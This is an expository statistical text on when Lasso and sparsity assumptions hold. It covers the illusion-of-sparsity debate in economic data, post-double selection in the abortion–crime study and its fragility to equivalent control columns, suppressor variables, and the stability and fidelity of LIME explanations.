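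More variables can also make the Lasso worse. Flynn, Hurvich and Simonoff (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of the Lasso to the Number of Predictor Variables*, assumed a sparse truth and uncorrelated predictors. They compared the lowest excess error the Lasso could achieve with all p predictors to the lowest it could achieve with only the relevant ones. If there is one relevant predictor, the probability that the irrelevant ones raise this error is

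Φ(|β|/σ) − 1/(2p)

where σ is the standard error of its coefficient β and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a coefficient of three standard errors and ten predictors, the probability is 95%. The term 1/(2p) is the probability that Leng and colleagues found for a prediction-tuned Lasso selecting the right set, in which case the irrelevant predictors do no harm.

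Flynn and colleagues simulated 100 observations with six relevant predictors. When they added 94 irrelevant ones, the Lasso's lowest excess error typically rose by more than 300%. One would expect an increase of about 50% from the theoretical bounds, but these only limit how large the error can be, and the error can grow at a different rate than its bound.

The simulations differ in what information the added variables carry. In the latent-factor model, every variable that a factor affects is a noisy measurement of that factor, so a larger pool gives the Lasso more good substitutes. In the simulations by Flynn and colleagues, the added variables carry no information about the outcome, and the Lasso needs a heavier penalty to exclude them.

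These results do not contradict persistence either, because persistence concerns the difference between two prediction errors, whereas Flynn and colleagues report a ratio. Least squares on their six relevant predictors would have an expected excess error of 0.24, compared with a noise variance of 4. Four times that excess error is 0.96, only about a quarter of the noise variance. In larger samples, the excess error can shrink towards zero while remaining several times what it would be without the irrelevant variables.

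In real data, giving the Lasso more candidate predictors can improve or worsen its predictions. Flynn and colleagues studied how HIV mutations affect resistance to six drugs, using about 800 to 1,100 samples per drug. They compared a Lasso on about 200 mutation sites with one that could also use all of the more than 22,000 pairwise interactions. Including the interactions greatly improved predictions for the drug 3TC but made them significantly worse for four of the other five drugs.

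### The illusion of sparsity in economic data

Economists have tried to measure directly whether their data are sparse. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) uses a Bayesian method, which updates a prior (a probability distribution for the unknown quantities) with the data. Its "spike-and-slab" prior sets each coefficient to exactly zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution centred on zero. A small q means a sparse model, while q = 1 gives a form of ridge regression. The variance of the normal distribution controls how strongly the method shrinks the coefficients it includes.

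They estimated both q and this variance, starting from a uniform prior on q. All the candidate predictors share one q, which makes it possible to learn q from the data. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022), which uses a related prior, points out that if every coefficient had its own inclusion probability, only the prior mean of that probability would affect the results.

Giannone and colleagues applied the method to six well-known data sets:

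| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | What the data favour for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 0.23 |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | Values near 1 |
| US stock-market return above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Almost any value |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate value |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Values near 0 |
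| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Values near 1 |

Only the murder data gave a clearly sparse model, in which the square of income had a 65% probability of inclusion and almost every other variable was rarely included. In the other five data sets, the method did not consistently exclude any predictor. For industrial production, a q of 0.23 suggests about 30 relevant predictors out of 130, but the data did not identify them. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at models with a very low q, clearer patterns appeared. They call this an "illusion of sparsity" because an analyst who assumes that few variables matter will seem to identify them.

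The count of five out of six overstates the evidence for dense models, because the stock-market data barely changed the uniform prior on q. Those data are weak evidence either way.

To test the method, Giannone and colleagues simulated 200 observations on 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 were relevant. The estimates of q were close to the truth when the predictors explained 25 or 50% of the variance in the outcome. When they explained only 5%, the method tended to find too few relevant predictors. A Lasso selected far too few when all 100 were relevant, but its penalty was set by a theoretical formula, and cross-validation often chooses a smaller penalty.

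They also compared predictions on held-out data. Averaging over models of all sizes usually predicted better than averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors, except on the murder data. Picking a single small model was typically worse still. The forms of Lasso they tried rarely beat the full average, and then only slightly.

### The reply about priors

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) used five of the six data sets to respond to an earlier draft. They argue that the method makes data look denser than they are, because including a variable with a tiny coefficient is almost the same as excluding it. In the stock-market data, two predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, but their coefficients, when included, were tightly concentrated around zero.

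Fava and Lopes then added two columns of random numbers to each data set. The method almost always excluded them from the murder data, with inclusion probabilities of 1.6% and 3.9%. In the data on growth across countries the probabilities were 56.1% and 55.2%, and in the stock-market data they were 71.0% and 48.4%. An inclusion probability of around one half in these two small data sets is therefore no evidence that a variable matters. Fava and Lopes used only one pair per data set, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

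In their most important test, they replaced the normal distribution for the non-zero coefficients with a t-distribution, which makes a few very large coefficients more plausible. Of the 138 variables in the court data, the number with an inclusion probability above 50% fell from 106 to 30. For industrial production, only 7 of the 130 predictors exceeded 50%, few enough that an economist might well call the model sparse.

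This does not show that the t-distribution gives the right answer. Fava and Lopes simulated 68 observations on 16 predictors, three of them relevant. Both priors worked well when there was little noise. With more noise, the normal prior included some irrelevant variables more than half the time, while the t prior more often missed a relevant variable.

The data cannot settle the disagreement about tiny coefficients. With 312 observations and standardised variables, the standard error of a coefficient is typically at least 0.05 if the predictors explain little of the outcome. Coefficients of 0 and 0.01 then fit about equally well, so the prior largely determines how many small coefficients count as zero. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perform poorly if the normal distribution is a bad approximation. They also note that it can make a sparse truth look dense when a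 combination of many irrelevant variables resembles a few relevant ones.

The held-out predictions are stronger evidence because they do not depend on how anyone counts tiny coefficients. They show that committing to one small model makes predictions worse, but not that most variables matter, since averaging over models can also help when the truth is sparse but the data cannot identify the relevant variables. Fava and Lopes say they do not contradict the original conclusion, and agree that economists should not assume sparsity without statistical evidence.

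Whether a model is sparse also depends on how the analyst defines the variables. Giannone and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends only on the first principal component of the predictors. This model has one non-zero coefficient if the components are used as the predictors, but it is dense in the original variables. The thousand-predictor example also has only one non-zero coefficient when written in terms of its factor, even though every measurement has a non-zero coefficient in the original model.

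### The bet on sparsity

A common defence of the Lasso is Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's "bet on sparsity" principle. Athey and Imbens (2019) quote a later version in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*. The argument is that the Lasso can recover a sparse truth well, and that although it will do badly if the truth is dense, so will every other method. Gelman compares this argument to Pascal's wager in the discussion of *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*.

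The argument is sound when the goal is to estimate many unrelated coefficients from limited data. In the thousand-predictor example, each coefficient is 0.001 and would have a standard error of about 1/√n, so a single coefficient would need about four million observations to reach two standard errors. Bratsberg and colleagues similarly reason that one might as well use a sparse predictor when p is much larger than n, because nobody can estimate the coefficients of such a model in that case. A short list of predictors also has practical advantages, such as letting a medical test measure only a few genes.

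Statisticians bet on sparsity because no other bet could succeed, but that is not evidence that the true coefficients are sparse. Good predictions from the Lasso are not evidence of sparsity either, because the Lasso can also predict well when every coefficient is non-zero.

A method can still do well with a dense truth if it assumes some other simple structure that the data have. If all 1,000 weights are equal, an analyst who assumes this has only one number to estimate, and 100 observations are enough to estimate it to within about 10%. The predictions and the coefficients would both be nearly as good as possible. Like sparsity, equal weighting is an assumption that can be wrong, and it would fail badly if only one predictor mattered.

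The true coefficients may also be partly sparse. Athey and Imbens note that it is often enough for a few variables to matter a lot and the rest very little. They call this approximate sparsity, and consider even this a very strong assumption. Methods that use the Lasso to choose control variables in causal studies often rely on it. In *A lava attack on the recovery of sums*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015) study a mixture of a few large coefficients and very many small ones, which they point out causes problems for both the Lasso and ridge regression. A Lasso that drops all the small coefficients can lose a lot of accuracy.

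Gelman questions whether recovering a dense model is a sensible goal. He argues that in social science no coefficient is exactly zero and the truth is a continuous mix of effects, so there is no separate set of true variables to miss. He still sees reasons to use sparse models, which can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable, since a larger model's results can depend on the details of its prior. In the court data, for example, changing the prior cut the number of likely predictors from 106 to 30.

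## Abortion and crime: reading one coefficient as an effect

Economists often use the Lasso to estimate the effect of one treatment, such as a policy, on an outcome when many control variables might influence both. They want only the treatment's coefficient, so selecting the wrong controls matters only if it changes that coefficient. Leaving out a control can change it a great deal even when the control is almost useless for prediction.

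Donohue and Levitt argued in 2001 that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States, both by making later generations smaller and by letting women have children when they were better able to raise them. But states with more abortions differ from other states in many ways, and some of those differences probably affect crime too. The estimated effect of abortion therefore depends on which controls the regression includes.

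### How a dropped control biases the estimate

Suppose an outcome depends on a treatment T and one control x:

y = αT + βx + ε

T, x and ε each have variance 1, T and x have a correlation of 0.9, β is 0.1, and there are 100 observations. If the analyst drops x, the coefficient on T includes part of x's effect. When T is one unit higher, x is on average 0.9 higher, which adds 0.09 to y. The estimate of α is therefore 0.09 too high on average, an error called omitted-variable bias. With a standard error of 0.1, a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 85% of the time.

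As with the small effects discussed earlier, dropping x is right for prediction, because it adds only 0.0019 to the prediction error, while estimating its coefficient adds 0.01. A significance test would usually drop x too. With both variables in the model, the coefficient of x has a standard error of 0.23, so it is significant at the 5% level in only about 7% of samples. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013) note in their *Supplementary Appendix for "Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls"* that with one control, Lasso-type methods behave like conservative versions of this test.

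At this sample size, dropping x makes the estimate of α more accurate, cutting its mean squared error from 0.053 to 0.018, but the confidence interval is too narrow to allow for the bias. In larger samples, dropping x also makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 observations, AIC would still drop x about half the time. In those samples, the bias of 0.09 would be 2.8 standard errors, and the 95% interval would contain the true effect only 19% of the time.

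### Selecting controls twice

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2014), in *Inference on Treatment Effects after Selection among High-Dimensional Controls*, proposed a method called post-double selection:

1. Run a Lasso that predicts the treatment from the controls.
2. Run a Lasso that predicts the outcome from the controls, leaving out the treatment.
3. Regress the outcome by least squares on the treatment and every control that either Lasso selected. The analyst can add other controls that seem important.

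In the example, the first step keeps x because its correlation of 0.9 with the treatment is very easy to detect. The final estimate is then unbiased, with a standard error of 0.23. The wider interval is correct, because T and x are too closely correlated for 100 observations to separate their effects well.

The method can miss some controls without biasing the estimate much, because the bias from omitting a control is the product of two numbers, the control's effect on the outcome and its correlation with the treatment. Both Lassos are likely to miss a control only if both numbers are small. If each is 0.1, the bias is 0.01, a tenth of the standard error.

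This advantage grows with the sample. The largest coefficient that a Lasso is likely to miss is roughly proportional to √(log p / n), so the bias from one missed control is roughly proportional to log p / n. The standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The biases from k relevant controls can add up, so the theory requires k log p to be small compared with √n. Under this and other conditions, Belloni and colleagues proved that the usual confidence intervals for the treatment's coefficient are valid in large samples even if the selection is imperfect. The guarantee doesn't cover the controls' coefficients.

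In their simulations, with 100 observations and 200 controls, selecting controls only for how well they predict the outcome could produce ten times as much bias as double selection. In one design, the distribution of the resulting estimates had two separate peaks, while the distribution under double selection was close to normal.

The debiased Lasso instead corrects the Lasso's own coefficient. One Lasso predicts the outcome from the treatment and the controls, giving a treatment coefficient a and residuals r. Another predicts the treatment from the controls, leaving residuals v. The corrected estimate is

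a + Σ vᵢrᵢ / Σ vᵢTᵢ

The residuals v are the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. If v is correlated with r, the first Lasso has left some of the treatment's effect unexplained, and the second term adds it back. If v came from least squares, the formula would give exactly the least-squares coefficient. With the Lasso, the remaining bias is again a product of two errors, one from each regression.

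### What double selection found

Donohue and Levitt used eight controls that change over time, such as police numbers, prisoners per capita and the poverty rate. Belloni and colleagues analysed year-to-year changes in 48 states, which gave 576 observations. They added squares and interactions of the controls, trends, and each state's initial conditions. Their earlier draft, *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (2012), uses 251 candidate controls and describes in detail which ones were selected.

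For violent crime, the Lasso selected ten controls that predicted the abortion rate and only one that predicted crime. For murder, it selected eight that predicted the abortion rate and none that predicted the murder rate, so selecting on the murder rate alone would have kept no candidate controls. The controls selected for violent crime explained 94% of the variance in the abortion measure but only 4% of the variance in crime, so this case resembles the worked example.

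With the selected controls in the regression, the estimated effects on violent crime and murder were too imprecise to establish even their sign. The effect on property crime was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. One important control was the state's initial abortion rate. States where abortion was common early on may have other lasting features that affect crime, and the data could not separate the effect of those features from the effect of abortion. Belloni and colleagues note that Donohue and Levitt's estimates could still be right, but only if no such features matter.

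### Equivalent columns, different estimates

The published analysis had 284 candidate controls, according to the tutorial *Double LASSO in Python*. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, rebuilt the full set, including 12 year effects, and found 303 columns, nine of them redundant. For example, the control that marks states with a new law on carrying concealed weapons is non-zero in only 21 observations, but the data include its interactions with 24 other variables, so three of these interactions add no information.

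An analyst has to delete nine columns to leave 294 controls, and there are about three trillion ways to do it. The choice makes no difference to least squares, which gives the same treatment coefficient every time. Kolesár and colleagues tried random choices with double selection. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Outcome | Least squares, all controls | Double selection, original columns | Double selection, other equivalent columns |
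|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 |
| Property crime | −0.154 (0.223) | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 |
| Murder | 2.240 (2.819) | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 to −0.061 |

An estimate of −0.160 means that violent crime falls by about 16% when the abortion measure rises by one, roughly its standard deviation across states in 1997. Kolesár and colleagues calculate that the estimates move by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors. The change matters most for property crime, where the estimate is three standard errors from zero at one end of the range and just over one at the other. For violent crime and murder, the estimates are statistically insignificant at both ends.

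Which coefficients are zero depends on which column the analyst deletes. Suppose crime is one unit higher in the South than in nine other regions, which are all alike. A regression with an intercept needs a reference region, whose column the analyst deletes. The South has a coefficient of 1 and the rest have zero if the reference is one of the nine, but all nine have a coefficient of −1 if the reference is the South. The predictions are identical, but the second version has nine times the Lasso penalty and is no longer sparse.

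Some problems are not sparse under any choice of a single reference category. If crime depends only on whether people are under 25, a model with one indicator for "under 25" needs only that coefficient, but a model with a separate indicator for each year of age needs many non-zero coefficients.

Squared variables raise a similar issue, because (x − 1)² needs one coefficient if the analyst subtracts 1 from x before squaring and two if not. When Kolesár and colleagues varied the number subtracted from each control, the estimate for violent crime ranged from −0.239 to 0.107, and the estimate for murder ranged from −0.338 to 0.128.

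They also re-examined two other studies. In one, Ferrara (2022) examined whether the deaths of semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. With 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls, the original method gave an estimate of 0.548, more than three standard errors from zero. Replacing the control columns with equivalent ones gave estimates from 0.242 to 0.657, and least squares gave 0.118 with a standard error of 0.126. Ferrara selected controls with significance tests, so the problem is not limited to the Lasso.

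The estimates in Enke's 2020 study of moral values and voting were more stable. Changing the reference categories moved the three estimates by only about a third to a half of a standard error. When the outcome was voting for Donald Trump in 2016, double selection gave −12.3 and least squares gave −12.4. Even with random regroupings of the categories, the estimate stayed between −12.9 and −11.2.

### Testing whether the controls are sparse

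Kolesár and colleagues developed two tests for use when p is below n. The first compares the treatment's coefficient under least squares and under a sparse method. Least squares does not need sparsity, so if sparsity holds, the two estimates should differ only because least squares is noisier. A large gap is therefore evidence against sparsity, which makes a sparse estimate a poor robustness check for a least-squares one. The second test checks whether least squares with all the controls fits much better than the model the Lasso selects. Researchers can apply it to the regression for either the outcome or the treatment.

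At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies, with a p-value below 1% each time. Running three tests per outcome raises the risk of a false rejection, but that is unlikely to explain p-values this low. For five outcomes, at least one test rejected sparsity under every version of the controls tried. The tests rarely rejected sparsity wrongly in simulations, but those simulations covered only an easy case, in which every true coefficient was zero.

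Double selection requires sparsity in both regressions. For murder, the outcome regression passed the test (p = 43%), but the regression for the abortion measure failed (p = 0.4%). This is consistent with Giannone and colleagues' finding that the murder data are sparse, since they looked only at what predicts murder.

In the violent-crime data, all the controls together leave well under 1% of the variance in the abortion measure unexplained, while the controls selected in the 2012 draft leave 5.5%. Double selection treats the extra variation as if it were random, which is probably the main reason its standard error is so much smaller than that of least squares (0.112 versus 0.755). If the unselected controls also affect crime, the smaller standard error overstates the estimate's precision.

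### When to use least squares

Kolesár and colleagues recommend least squares unless p is close to n or larger. Under standard assumptions, including constant noise variance, exploiting sparsity can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction p/n. If p is a fifth of n, confidence intervals shrink by at most about 11%. With many controls, however, the usual robust standard errors for least squares are invalid, and analysts need newer formulas.

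The advice would apply to most published work. Kolesár and colleagues surveyed 50 highly cited empirical papers, of which 47 used a version of double selection. Among the 35 for which they could determine the number of controls (p) and observations (n), only one had p greater than n, and about 62% of the regressions had p below a fifth of n. In 76% of cases, the text did not specify the columns well enough for a reader to reconstruct them.

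The advice is less useful for the abortion data, where p is about half of n. The 95% least-squares interval for violent crime runs from about −1.5 to 1.5, which is compatible with almost any effect. The study of toy cars on Amazon had more features than cars, which ruled out ordinary least squares. Kolesár and colleagues accept that such cases require some restriction on the controls, but want researchers to justify that restriction for the particular columns they use.

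### Bias when the truth really is sparse

Double selection can fail even when only a few controls matter. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, simulated a treatment with no effect and five relevant controls. Each control had the same coefficient in the treatment and outcome equations. The table gives this coefficient for controls with variance 1. The biases are calculated from the design for cases where both Lassos miss all five controls:

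| n | p | Coefficient of each relevant control | Relevant controls selected | Bias | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0.05 | Almost never any | 0.012 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.15 | Almost never any | 0.101 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.5 | Almost always all | About 0 | About 0 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 | Almost never any | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.15 | Almost always all | About 0 | About 0 |

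The bias is worst when coefficients are small enough for both Lassos to miss but large enough to matter. In the second row, a 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 38% of the time. Even with 10,000 observations, k log p / √n is still 0.41, so the large-sample theory provides little reassurance.

These simulations used a theoretical formula to set the penalty. Cross-validation gave a lighter penalty that reduced the bias in this design, but it worked poorly in some designs where the treatment had a real effect. Wüthrich and Zhu therefore found no simple rule for choosing the penalty.

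They also examined how eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, affects household wealth. With all 9,915 households and 167 controls, the estimated effect was $6,624 using double selection and $6,752 using least squares. Without controls, it was $35,670. Double selection worked well on the full sample, but it could be substantially biased in random subsamples of 400 to 1,600 households.

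Wüthrich and Zhu advise adding controls that theory suggests and checking whether the estimate changes under a heavier penalty. Like Kolesár and colleagues, they consider least squares a good alternative when p is below n.

Belloni and colleagues had already defended selection in their 2012 draft. They argued that a researcher who picks a few controls by hand may leave out something important, but will learn almost nothing about the effect by using all 251. They offered double selection as a systematic compromise, and no other feasible method outperformed it in their simulations. They also said that their guarantee excludes models with many small coefficients. As partial protection, they suggested adding a ridge prediction of the treatment, which uses every control, to the variables the Lasso can select. This made the tests more reliable but the estimates less accurate.

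This is a good argument for using double selection rather than selecting controls once, which Wüthrich and Zhu also regard as inferior. It is a weaker argument for using double selection rather than least squares with a moderate number of controls, and researchers still have to defend their particular set of columns.

### Predictors that only cancel noise

Even exact coefficients can mislead. Suppose the outcome is a signal s, and the analyst has two measurements:

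x₁ = s + u

x₂ = u

where u is noise unrelated to s. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example. The best prediction is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly, so the coefficients are 1 and −1. Yet x₂ is completely unrelated to the outcome. It has a large coefficient because subtracting it removes the noise from x₁. Statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor variable.

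*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then subtracts the part of blood pressure that is due to age, so age has a negative coefficient. Someone might wrongly conclude that growing older protects against the disease.

A sparse method should keep a suppressor if the aim is prediction. If s and u both have variance 1, x₁ alone explains only half the variance of s. With unlimited data and a penalty weight of 0.1 (on the scale that uses half the prediction error), the Lasso gives coefficients of 0.8 and −0.7. The Elastic net, which adds a squared penalty of the same weight, gives 0.75 and −0.58. Both methods are correct to keep x₂, since it belongs to the best linear predictor.

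In 2014, Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in brain imaging. An electrode on the scalp picks up activity from several parts of the brain, along with disturbances such as eye movements. A model that infers a mental state from many electrodes may give a large weight to an electrode that records only a disturbance, because the model can use it to remove that disturbance from the other recordings. That electrode's location would then look important for the mental state on a map of the weights.

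As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with the covariance between that predictor and the model's output, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). They call the result an activation pattern. In the two-measurement example, the output s has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the suppressor x₂ gets a value of 0.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. This is slightly overstated, because the coefficient of −1 correctly describes how the model calculates its prediction. The mistake is to read it as a relationship between x₂ and the outcome.

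*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that an activation pattern depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. The pattern is therefore stable when predictors are near-copies. For two predictors with a correlation of 0.99, the fits (2, 0) and (0, 2) have nearly identical patterns, (2, 1.98) and (1.98, 2). But the pattern cannot show which predictor matters. For the heating controller wired to only one of two such thermometers, the correct coefficients are (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0.99), so the irrelevant thermometer looks almost as important as the connected one.

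## Sparse linear explanations of a black-box model

If a bank decides on loans with a Lasso model that uses four variables, the four coefficients fully explain each decision, even if they are misleading about who repays. The Lasso might select other variables if fitted to a different sample, but the original coefficients would still correctly explain the original decisions. Rudin has argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, take the same view of medicine and warn that explanations added afterwards are approximations that can be inconsistent or misleading.

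Many systems, called black boxes, are too complicated to read this way. Researchers often explain a black box with a second, sparse model that imitates it. The sparse model's coefficients are estimates, so they can misrepresent the black box, which can itself misrepresent the world.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explained a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). A large weight on "Posting" therefore described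 the classifier correctly without showing that the word had any real connection to atheism.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method behind these explanations, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a sparse linear model to the black box's behaviour near that input. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Represent each word by a variable that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing.
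2. Make many altered copies of the text by removing random sets of words.
3. Run the black box on each copy and record its output, such as the probability that the text is about atheism.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Relax the Lasso penalty until K words have entered the model, then refit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

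For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words. Some versions skip the Lasso and keep every feature.

LIME has an advantage over the analyses of house prices and genes because its user controls the predictors and can remove one word while keeping another. The words are still somewhat correlated, because LIME randomly picks how many words to remove as well as which ones. A copy that lacks one word therefore probably lacks many others. In a long text, any two words have a correlation of about 1/3 before weighting. But if every pair has the same positive correlation, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is always below 1. With ten relevant words and a correlation of 1/3, it is at most 0.83. So if the black box is linear near the input, the Lasso can find the right words given enough copies.

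### Equally faithful explanations

The fidelity of an explanation is how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues measure the lack of it by

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, g(z) is the explanation's and π(z) is the copy's weight. This is a weighted prediction error with the black box's output as the outcome, so high fidelity does not guarantee the right coefficients if features move together.

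Suppose a classifier gives a text a score of 0.8 if it contains the word "Francisco" and 0.2 otherwise, and ignores the word "San". If someone makes the altered copies by removing whole phrases, the two words always appear or disappear together. An explanation then has perfect fidelity whether it puts a weight of 0.6 on "Francisco", 0.6 on "San", or 0.3 on each. The Lasso penalty is the same for all three, while the Elastic net penalty is smallest for the equal split.

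Copies that contain only one of the two words can distinguish these explanations. The table gives fidelity as the R² for the classifier's scores. Each word is present in half of the copies, all copies have equal weight, and each explanation is scaled to fit as well as possible:

| Copies with only one of the words | Weight on "Francisco" | Equal weights | Weight on "San" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
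| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

If 1% of the copies contain only one of the two words, an explanation based entirely on the wrong word still has an R² of 0.96. Few linear explanations of a complicated black box fit that well, even with the right features.

Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME alters features independently, so it may run the black box on inputs unlike any real data. Patel cites earlier work showing that someone can exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. Making the altered inputs realistic would prevent that, but features that go together in real data would then also move together in those inputs, making their effects harder to separate.

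### Explanations that change between runs

Since LIME makes its copies at random, two runs can explain the same prediction differently. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast-cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one of its predictions. Each run used 1,000 new copies and selected five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and their order varied. Zhou and colleagues attribute this instability to the random copies and to the Lasso's tendency to select false variables early in its path.

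Their remedy is to test, before each feature enters, whether its correlation with the residuals is clearly higher than the runner-up's. If the test gives a p-value of p and the analyst requires α, the method increases the number of copies from n to about

n × (z_α / z_p)²

where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With 1,000 copies, a p-value of 0.2 and a required level of 0.05, it would need about 3,800. If two features matter equally, no number of copies is enough, so the method needs an upper limit.

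More copies also cannot remove differences caused by how the user sets up LIME. To remove a patch from an image, LIME has to fill the gap. *GLIME* (2023) compared six fillings, including black, white and the patch's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 copies, different fillings gave a different most influential patch in more than 30% of comparisons. This is not an estimation error, because turning a patch black may really have a different effect from turning it white. But a reader who sees only one explanation will not know that it depends on the filling.

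*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) points out that people who see an explanation change cannot tell what caused the change. To address this, Patel first measured how much explanations vary between runs when nothing else has changed. The black box was a random forest that used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age ranges, with the ranges set in two different ways. LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than its usual variation between runs in only two of these six conditions.

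LIME's fidelity stayed almost constant across the six conditions, so it did not indicate when the coefficients had changed. The feature ranking was also very stable, and the top three features were usually the same. This task was easier than the one Zhou and colleagues set, because LIME kept all 12 features and used 5,000 copies. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes separate indices for the stability of the selected variables and of their coefficients, since one can be stable when the other is not.

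### Recovering features that are known to matter

A stable explanation can still be wrong, so researchers also test LIME on models whose workings they know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. With K = 10 and 15,000 perturbed copies of each review, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used.

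That is good evidence that LIME works on simple models. But the test measured only how many of the words used by the model LIME found, not how many irrelevant words it included. If a model used four words in a review, a list of ten could include all four and score 100% with six wrong entries.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations of its predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible clue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

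Recovery is harder when the black box uses different features for different inputs. Suppose its output is x₁ when x₃ is positive and x₂ when x₃ is negative, and the features are independent. For an input with x₃ = −0.5, only x₂ affects the output. But some of the altered copies have a positive x₃, so the explanation also includes x₁. If x₃ in the weighted copies is normally distributed around −0.5, the coefficient of x₁ is 0.02 when the standard deviation is 0.25, 0.16 when it is 0.5 and 0.31 when it is 1. More copies would make these numbers more precise but would not bring them closer to zero.

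*Regional Explanations* (2026) also finds problems with LIME on a piecewise-linear model with independent features, and reports that a slight change in bandwidth can change the coefficients considerably.

### The number of queries an explanation needs

Each run of the black box, or query, takes time. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat explanation as support recovery with a limited number of queries. In their basic model, the output for one altered copy is

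y = Φ₁z₁ + … + Φ_d z_d + ε

where zⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not, and only k of the d coefficients are non-zero. Identifying the right set among all sets of k features takes log₂(d choose k) bits of information. If each query supplies at most C bits, a reliable explanation needs at least

log₂(d choose k) / C

queries. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if an explanation requires more than C bits per query, the probability of finding the right set falls to zero as the problem grows, whatever the method. If it requires fewer, an exhaustive search over all sets of k features succeeds with a probability approaching 1.

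The test used 12 features, two of them relevant, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. Exhaustive search became reliable at close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. The Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed more still. The Lasso can therefore give a wrong explanation even when the queries contain enough information to identify the right features. But exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

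The theory also shows why finer image patches can make explanations worse. An object such as a face covers more patches when they are smaller. If a tenth of the patches matter, increasing the total from 60 to 300 raises the information needed to identify them from 26 to 137 bits. If only five matter in both cases, it rises from 22 to 34 bits. In a test that used 300 queries on a photograph, the explanation's match with the true face region fell sharply as the number of patches approached 300.

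The limit is only a rough guide for a real network. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the network's departures from linearity as random noise, but a real network usually gives the same output every time it receives the same input. In simulations with feature interactions but no random noise, both the Lasso and ridge regression kept making mistakes even when the linear part of the output was fairly strong.

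### Faithful on average, wrong about the decision

Fidelity is an average over many nearby inputs, but a person refused a loan wants that one decision explained. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) therefore require an explanation to reproduce the black box's output exactly for the input being explained, with at most k non-zero coefficients. They code each feature as −1 or +1, and outputs lie between −1 and +1.

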